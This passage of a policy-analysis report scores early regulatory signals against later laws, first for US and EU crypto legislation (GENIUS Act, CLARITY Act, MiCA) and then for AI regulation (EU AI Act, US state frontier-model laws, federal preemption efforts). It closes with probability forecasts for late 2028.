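The stablecoin bill passed the Senate by 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour. With that much support in both parties, a stablecoin law would probably have passed eventually, so the election affected when it passed more than whether it did.

The bill had also lost a procedural vote, 48 to 49, on 8 May 2025. After some changes to the text, it won the next one eleven days later with 66 votes. Losing such a vote is therefore weak evidence that a bill will fail, at least while negotiations continue.

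### How the CLARITY Act stalled

The rest of the market needed a second law. The House passed one version in May 2024, by 279 to 136, but the Senate did not pass it. The House then passed the CLARITY Act in July 2025. By December that bill had stalled in the Senate, where lawmakers were divided over money laundering and over platforms that let people trade without an intermediary (Insurance Journal, 2025).

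The CLARITY Act would give most oversight to the CFTC and the rest to the SEC. Lummis says the SEC's share would include anything "economically or functionally equivalent to a security". Critics told NPR that the industry wanted the CFTC because it expected lighter supervision. The CFTC also had a small budget and had recently lost many of its staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Bill Languishes in Senate, Leaving Tiny CFTC in Limbo* (2026).

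Splitting the subject between two agencies also split it between two Senate committees. The Agriculture Committee, which oversees the CFTC, approved its part on 29 January 2026 without Democratic support. The Banking Committee had planned to vote two weeks earlier but postponed the session after Coinbase announced it could not support the draft, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto Market Regulation Is Running Out of Time at the Finish Line*. The committee finally voted on 14 May, after a delay of four months in an election year.

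Banks slowed the bill further. The GENIUS Act stops issuers from paying interest on stablecoins, but exchanges can still offer rewards to customers who hold them. Banks fear losing deposits to such offers, and in May the American Bankers Association urged its members' chief executives to press the committee for tighter wording (Long, 2026). *Senate adjourns without Clarity Act vote* (Ostroff and Sommerfield, 2026) describes the banks' aim as closing a loophole in the GENIUS Act.

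A dispute over President Trump's crypto income did the most to stop the bill. His financial disclosures listed over $1.4 billion of income from his family's crypto ventures in 2025, according to the law firm Steptoe. Democrats wanted a rule to keep officials from profiting from the industry they regulate. In the Banking Committee, Senator Chris Van Hollen proposed barring the president, the vice president and members of Congress from owning or taking part in crypto businesses. The committee rejected the amendment 13 to 11 and then approved the bill 15 to 9, Coinspeaker (2026) reported.

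Two Democrats, Angela Alsobrooks and Ruben Gallego, voted for the bill in committee, which made it look bipartisan. But both said they would oppose it on the Senate floor without a concrete ethics rule, according to NOTUS's *Senate Punts Crypto Bill, But Regulation Fight Likely Before Midterms*. That condition was a much better predictor than their committee votes.

Republicans published the final text on 14 September, the day before the floor vote, with stronger terms on ethics and consumer protection (IANS, *US Senate unveils final cryptocurrency bill*, 2026). Democrats still considered the ethics terms too weak. The motion to take up the bill needed 60 votes and failed by 49 to 50 (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). Four Republicans, both independents and every Democrat who voted opposed it (EconoTimes, *Senate Vote Leaves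 CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*, 2026). Even with those four Republicans, the motion would have been seven votes short. In July, Fortune (2026) had quoted a supporter who said the bill had enough votes.

None of the guidance, state laws or lawsuits between 2013 and 2023 concerned this dispute. The Trump family moved into cryptocurrency on a large scale only in 2024 and 2025, so no one could have predicted from the earlier signs what would block the bill.

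### What the November elections change

The CLARITY Act will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In mid-November, Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, judged that unlikely, as Polymarket traders had in October. There appears to have been no second vote on the CLARITY Act by early December, whereas the GENIUS Act had its second vote within eleven days of its first defeat.

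Democrats won both chambers on 3 November (St. George, 2026, *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*). They will choose the committee chairs from January, usually by seniority. The senior Democrats on the two financial committees are Maxine Waters in the House and Elizabeth Warren in the Senate. Both have voted against every major crypto bill, according to the industry newsletter Bankless. Brown has won a Senate seat in Ohio, two years after the industry helped to unseat him.

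Daodu reports that House Democrats are discussing a broader bill that builds on Waters's proposed bill of rights for crypto investors. The bill would probably contain a strict ethics rule. It would then need either a two-thirds vote in both chambers or the signature of Trump, whose income the rule would restrict. Trump has already promised to veto the Democrats' agenda (Colvin, Jalonick and Weissert, 2026, *Democrats win US Senate, ending Republican dominance*). A federal market law before 2029 therefore looks less likely than it did in the summer, and any law that passes is likely to be stricter than the CLARITY Act.

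Lobbying seems to have mattered less this time. Fortune (2026) reported that Fairshake had $193 million in January, but the bill's sponsors still lost control of Congress. However, Fairshake supports candidates in both parties, and some of the Democrats who take their seats next January may be indebted to it.

### The signs scored

The table uses the same ten-year window as the tables for drones and ride-hailing, and counts only federal law.

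| Sign | Date | Binding federal law that followed | Lead time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury guidance on money transmission | March 2013 | Money-laundering statute, January 2021 | 7 years 10 months | Hit, position kept |
| Tax guidance treating tokens as property | March 2014 | Statute on broker reporting, November 2021 | 7 years 8 months | Hit, position kept |
| New York's licence | June 2015 | GENIUS Act, July 2025, for stablecoins only | 10 years 1 month | False alarm |
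| CFTC order on bitcoin | September 2015 | None | None | False alarm |
| SEC report on The DAO | July 2017 | None | 9 years 5 months so far | Pending, position largely abandoned |
| Wyoming's bank charter | February 2019 | None | 7 years 10 months so far | Pending |
| SEC staff framework | April 2019 | None | 7 years 8 months so far | Pending, position largely abandoned |
| Regulators' report on stablecoins | November 2021 | GENIUS Act, July 2025 | 3 years 8 months | Hit, but without the limit to banks |
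| New York's stablecoin guidance | June 2022 | GENIUS Act, July 2025 | 3 years 1 month | Hit, position kept |
| SEC suit against Coinbase | June 2023 | None | 3 years 6 months so far | Pending, suit dropped |

Four of the six settled signs were hits, a precision of 67%, the same as for drones. But if none of the pending signs leads to a law in time, precision will fall to 40%. New York's licence missed the window by less than a month. Allowing eleven years and accepting a law on stablecoins as a match would raise the score to five out of six. Like the lists for drones and ride-hailing, this one is biased towards success.

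The lead times are too long to be much use. A firm that saw the Treasury's guidance in 2013 and expected a statute soon would have been wrong for almost eight years. The two signs that came closest to the GENIUS Act were both about stablecoins, but a forecaster could not have learned even from them that the date depended on the 2024 election.

A crisis did not predict the timing of a law any better. The exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. Congress passed a safety law within about a year of the Farmington mine explosion, but four years after FTX's collapse it has still not passed a law on crypto exchanges. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a leading advocate of a bipartisan Senate bill to put the market under the CFTC. The scandal probably made that bill harder to support, though it strengthened the case for regulation.

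### The European Union's route

The EU's signs were fewer and more orderly. In July 2014 the European Banking Authority described the rules that virtual currencies would need and advised national supervisors to discourage banks from holding them in the meantime. In January 2019 the Authority and the EU's markets regulator advised the Commission that existing financial law did not cover many tokens. The Commission opened a consultation that December and proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) in September 2020, together with the pilot regime for tokenised securities. Parliament approved MiCA in April 2023, and it became law on 31 May.

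Under MiCA, a firm that runs an exchange or holds tokens for customers needs authorisation from one member state and can then operate in all of them. Issuers must publish a document that describes the token and its risks, and stablecoin issuers must also hold reserves. Tokens that already count as securities stay under the older rules.

| Starting point | Time to adoption, May 2023 | Time until MiCA applied in full, December 2024 |
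|---|---|---|
| Banking Authority's opinion, July 2014 | 8 years 10 months | 10 years 5 months |
| Advice to the Commission, January 2019 | 4 years 4 months | 5 years 11 months |
| Consultation, December 2019 | 3 years 5 months | 5 years |
| Proposal, September 2020 | 2 years 8 months | 4 years 3 months |

Counting from the first official documents, the EU took almost nine years to get a law, and the United States took 12 years and 4 months to get a narrower one. That gap is smaller than people often suggest. The EU's advantage came after the Commission had started to consult.

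The 2019 advice also predicted MiCA's scope well, since the regulation covers the tokens that the two agencies had found to fall outside existing law. It predicted the stablecoin rules less well. Five months after the advice, Facebook announced its Libra currency, and governments worried that a private currency might displace their own. MiCA can force the issuer of a foreign-currency stablecoin to stop issuing it if people in the EU use it too widely for payments.

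National laws came first, as they had with drones. Malta passed a crypto law in 2018 and France in 2019, and in 2020 Germany began to license firms that hold tokens for customers. Firms working across borders again had a reason to want one set of rules.

### Why a proposal meant more in Brussels

In the EU, normally only the Commission can propose a law, and it usually consults and studies the costs first. A Commission proposal is therefore more like a US agency's proposed rule than a bill newly introduced in Congress.

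EU legislation also has more time to pass, because a pending proposal can carry over to a newly elected Parliament. MiCA took 32 months from proposal to adoption. In the US, where bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, it would have expired at least once, and its supporters would have had to start again with different legislators.

The voting rules probably mattered less for the CLARITY Act than its supporters suggest. MiCA needed a majority in Parliament and the support of at least 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. The Senate's 60-vote requirement is also demanding, but the CLARITY Act did not win even a simple majority on 15 September.

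MiCA also avoided the dispute that divided Washington over which agency should regulate crypto. National regulators supervise most crypto firms under MiCA, and tokens that counted as securities stayed under existing securities law, so no existing regulator had to give up much authority. In the United States, any market law has to take power from the SEC or deny it to the CFTC.

MiCA became law, but some Commission proposals fail. In January 2017 the Commission proposed a regulation on the privacy of electronic communications, which was meant to apply from May 2018. Parliament and the Council never agreed on a text, and in February 2025, eight years after making the proposal, the Commission announced that it would withdraw it.

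## What do the early signs say about AI regulation?

The European Union regulated artificial intelligence in much the same way as cryptocurrency, moving from expert advice to a Commission proposal and then to a law that applies in every member state. In the United States the early signs have led mostly to state laws. Congress has not yet set safety rules for the companies that build the most advanced models.

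### The European Union's AI Act

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published voluntary ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which listed seven requirements. The Commission proposed a binding law in April 2021, and the AI Act appeared in the EU's official journal on 12 July 2024, five years and three months after the guidelines.

The guidelines predicted much of the act's content. Apart from its outright bans, the act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications or marks exams. Four of the guidelines' seven requirements (human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and care over data) became duties for these systems. The requirement on society and the environment stayed largely voluntary.

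Neither the guidelines nor the proposal gave any sign of the rules on general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the Council added the chapter containing those rules during negotiations. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, 19 months after the proposal.

In mid-2026 the EU amended the act and moved several of its dates.

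| Duty | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one AI sandbox in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
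| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The best warning of the delay came from the bodies that write technical standards. A company that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the act, so firms were waiting for them. In May 2023, the Commission requested the standards by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and published the first standard only in October 2026. Anyone tracking the April deadline had about a year's notice that the high-risk rules might be delayed.

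Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the amendments more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels only gained time. But the amendments also added a ban on "nudification" apps, which was not in the 2024 text and which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as the ninth prohibited practice.

### What companies promised before the law required it

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to let outsiders test their models, protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), mark AI-generated content and report on what their models could and could not do. That October, President Biden built on these promises with an executive order that required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations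 and share their safety test results. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports in September 2024, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The training-compute threshold in Biden's executive order, 10^26 operations, remained in use after the order was revoked. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds the same figure in state laws from California, New York and Illinois, and in a House draft of June 2026. Biden's order was a poor predictor of a federal rule but a good predictor of which models state laws would cover.

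Several duties in those state laws also began as company policy.

| Duty | Voluntary version | First binding state version | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated content | White House commitments, July 2023 | California, September 2024 | 1 year 2 months |
| Publish a safety framework | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | California, September 2025 | 2 years |
| Report on each new model | White House commitments, July 2023 | California, September 2025 | 2 years 2 months |
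| Submit to outside checks | White House commitments, July 2023 | Illinois, July 2026 | 3 years |

The early signs match binding law least closely on outside checks. Companies had promised to let outsiders test their models, but auditors in Illinois will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Each company therefore writes part of what the law requires of it, which gives it a reason to promise less in its framework.

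The table leaves out the 2023 pledges to study AI's social risks and to build AI for society's greatest challenges, which no state has turned into legal duties. The commitments also did not include some measures that became law, such as deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the government and protection for whistleblowers.

Federal guidance has had a smaller effect. In January 2023 NIST, the US standards agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Colorado's 2024 AI act required companies to take it into account, and a Texas law of 2025 gives companies that follow it a defence. Congress has not made the framework binding on private companies.

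In June 2026 Trump set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can let federal agencies assess their most advanced models before release. If the 2023 pattern holds, binding versions will appear in two or three years, most likely in the states first.

### Three governors with objections

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in May 2024. It required companies that made or used high-risk systems to take care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026) reports that legislators failed to agree on changes in the 2025 regular session, and in a special session agreed only to delay the law until June 2026.

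On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI act, which never took effect. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers only automated tools used for "consequential decisions" and drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the change to the governor's doubts and to federal scrutiny.

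In August 2024, California's legislature passed a safety bill for the most advanced AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He signed a milder bill in September 2025. The vetoed bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, while the new law mainly requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but wrote that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with legislators to change it. The March 2026 amendments cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the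 RAISE Act*). They also adopted California's definition of a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

In all three states, the governor objected and a narrower law followed. This took two years in Colorado, one in California and about three months in New York. Three cases are few, but a governor's statement at signing is easy to check. A Colorado company that read Governor Polis's statement in 2024 would have had good reason to postpone its most expensive preparations.

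Ideas from California's first bill survived its veto, though. The bill would have required yearly outside audits, and Illinois made that requirement law in July 2026. It would also have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and two plans now before Congress would let the federal government block a model.

### Will the state laws spread?

Illinois was the third state to regulate developers of the most advanced models, and the first to require yearly outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three states' laws use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislature acted before California's law existed, so California can't have prompted the original New York bill. But New York then rewrote its law to match California's,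 which is better evidence of diffusion.

Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A large developer can hardly avoid them, so other states may see little to gain from passing their own law unless it is stricter.

Democrats controlled the government in all three states, so similar laws will probably pass in no more states than Democrats govern. Virginia took a weaker step in 2026, when its legislature considered a licensing system for outside auditors but ordered a study instead.

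### Congress and the state laws

Republicans in Congress first tried to use the 2025 budget bill to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, later cut to five. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported a second attempt, which also failed. Later plans have been narrower.

| Date | Plan | State laws it would override | Status |
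|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ban in the budget bill | Most AI laws, for ten years and then five | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | None directly, but it orders lawsuits and withholds some broadband money | No court ruling yet |
| June 2026 | House draft | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Sponsors replaced it |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties on developers in three areas | In committee |
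| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | State AI laws, extent unclear | No published text |
| November 2026 | House sponsor's new plan | Only laws weaker than the federal one | For the next Congress |

Trump's order did not stop states from passing AI laws. Hochul signed New York's eight days later, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were legislating more. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's act, but the state replaced it before any court had ruled (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Polis had already wanted changes for two years, so the lawsuits may only have made them more urgent.

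The House draft of June 2026 came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois but leave states free to regulate how people use AI. Brad Carson, who leads an AI safety advocacy group, called the override a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Industry and labour groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

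The state laws were a very good guide to the draft's contents. The Future of Privacy Forum compared them with the draft duty by duty and found the same safety frameworks, model reports and whistleblower protections in both. Developers would have 15 days to report a serious incident, as in California, rather than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow. The draft would require outside audits every six months, twice as often as Illinois does.

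Seven weeks later the same sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, backed by three members from each party (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). It goes further than any state law in one respect, because it would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day (Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)). In November Trahan proposed changing the bill so that stronger state laws would stay in force.

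The Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz are negotiating an AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block unsafe ones, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators disagree over who should run the safety tests.

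Cruz and Klobuchar have already got one AI-related law through Congress, the Take It Down Act of May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Nearly every state already had a law against sharing such images, so here the state laws did come before a national one. But the act left those laws in place and had almost no opponents in either chamber.

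### Forecasts of AI laws

Most published forecasts of AI legislation are expressed in words rather than numbers. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said AI legislation would take months, not years. More than three years later, Congress has passed no broad AI law.

Journalists who expected little from Congress made better predictions. In late September 2026, News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that Congress was unlikely to act on the dangers of AI before the November elections, and it did not. Two weeks earlier, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, had found more lawmakers willing to regulate but no quick path to a law. House members from both parties were urging their leaders to act at once (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Such appeals are weak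 evidence that a law is coming, since members do not need to make them when a vote is already scheduled.

The only numerical record is Le and colleagues' finding that 2.5% of AI bills in Congress were enacted. At that rate, few of the dozens of bills that Bullis (2026) counted in September, in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, would become law.

### The signs scored

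The table uses the same ten-year window as the earlier ones and counts state laws as well as national ones.

| Sign | Date | Binding law that followed | Lead time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ethics guidelines | April 2019 | AI Act, July 2024 | 5 years 3 months | Hit |
| EU proposal | April 2021 | AI Act, July 2024 | 3 years 3 months | Hit |
| NIST's risk framework | January 2023 | Colorado's act, May 2024 | 1 year 4 months | Undone before it applied |
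| White House commitments | July 2023 | California's content-marking law, September 2024 | 1 year 2 months | Hit, by state law |
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | California's safety law, September 2025 | 1 year 11 months | Hit, by state law |
| Colorado's act | May 2024 | Colorado's weaker replacement, May 2026 | 2 years | Wrong direction |
| California's vetoed bill | August 2024 | California's safety law, September 2025 | 1 year 1 month | Hit, but milder |
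| California's safety law | September 2025 | Illinois's law, July 2026 | 9 months | Hit, but stricter |
| Trump's order against state laws | December 2025 | No federal override | 1 year so far | Pending |

Six of the eight settled AI signs (75%) were hits, but that rate can't be compared with the scores for drones or cryptocurrency. None of the AI signs is ten years old, so none can yet be counted as a false alarm just because no law has followed.

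The score changes even more depending on which governments' laws count. If only national or EU-wide laws count, the two European signs are the only hits, and both preceded the same act. The American signs from 2023 would all still be pending, with about seven years left.

### Purchasing rules for AI

In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and in December the White House budget office told agencies to write those terms into their contracts. The closest equivalent outside federal purchasing is a statement on AI accuracy that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026. The statement is guidance, and the commission proposed it partly to argue that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's. The next president could revoke the purchasing order without Congress, as with the minimum wage for contractors.

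Security bans have a stronger record of predicting binding law. In early 2025 several states barred DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, from government devices, and that December the annual defence act required the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called for barring Chinese models with downloadable weights from all federal contract work and from sensitive infrastructure (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). They named Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies that use such models.

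### Four questions for the end of 2028

**Will Congress put safety duties on developers of the most advanced models?** Sponsors in both parties, three similar state laws and a set of duties that the largest companies already follow point towards a law. The number of states with such laws grew from one in September 2025 to three in July 2026. From that growth, Connor and Clauset's simplified curve predicts a national law in May 2028, assuming a threshold of 25 states. But the same method predicted a national privacy law in 2026, and the curve ignores the party ceiling.

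The FRONTIER Act will lapse with the current Congress, and Democrats will control the next one. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard. But the White House wants a "minimally burdensome" rule that replaces state laws, while the House sponsors are rewriting their bill to keep the stronger ones. No bill of this kind appears to have cleared a committee, so the chance of a federal standard is probably below the 31% for Senate bills that have. It should be well above 2.5%, because any of several bills could create the standard. About 20% to 25% seems reasonable.

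**Will Congress stop states from enforcing stricter safety laws for AI developers?** The signs suggest it won't. Congress has rejected the idea twice, and the House sponsors have narrowed their plan each time they revised it. California, New York and Illinois have 95 of the 435 seats in the House, and members from those states would be voting to weaken their own states' laws. The Senate draft is the main sign that Congress might override state laws. The chance of an override is perhaps 10%, lower than the chance of a law that adds duties, because an override would almost certainly need to be part of such a law.

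The EU's rules for high-risk AI uses currently look slightly more likely than not to apply on 2 December 2027. The EU has already postponed them once, partly because standards were not ready, and most of those standards are still unfinished. But the rules will apply on that date unless the EU passes another law to delay them. The last such law took roughly seven months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025, so if the Commission has not proposed another delay by early summer 2027, the date will probably hold.

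**Will the United States ban Chinese AI models?** A ban on their use by government contractors is more likely than not by the end of 2028. The two committee chairs who want one lose their posts in January, but both parties have supported such bans before, and Congress passes a defence act every year that could include one. A ban for private buyers is unlikely by then, since the purchasing bans on Huawei, Kaspersky and Chinese drones took four to seven years to lead to wider ones. It would also be harder to enforce, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it without the developer's help.
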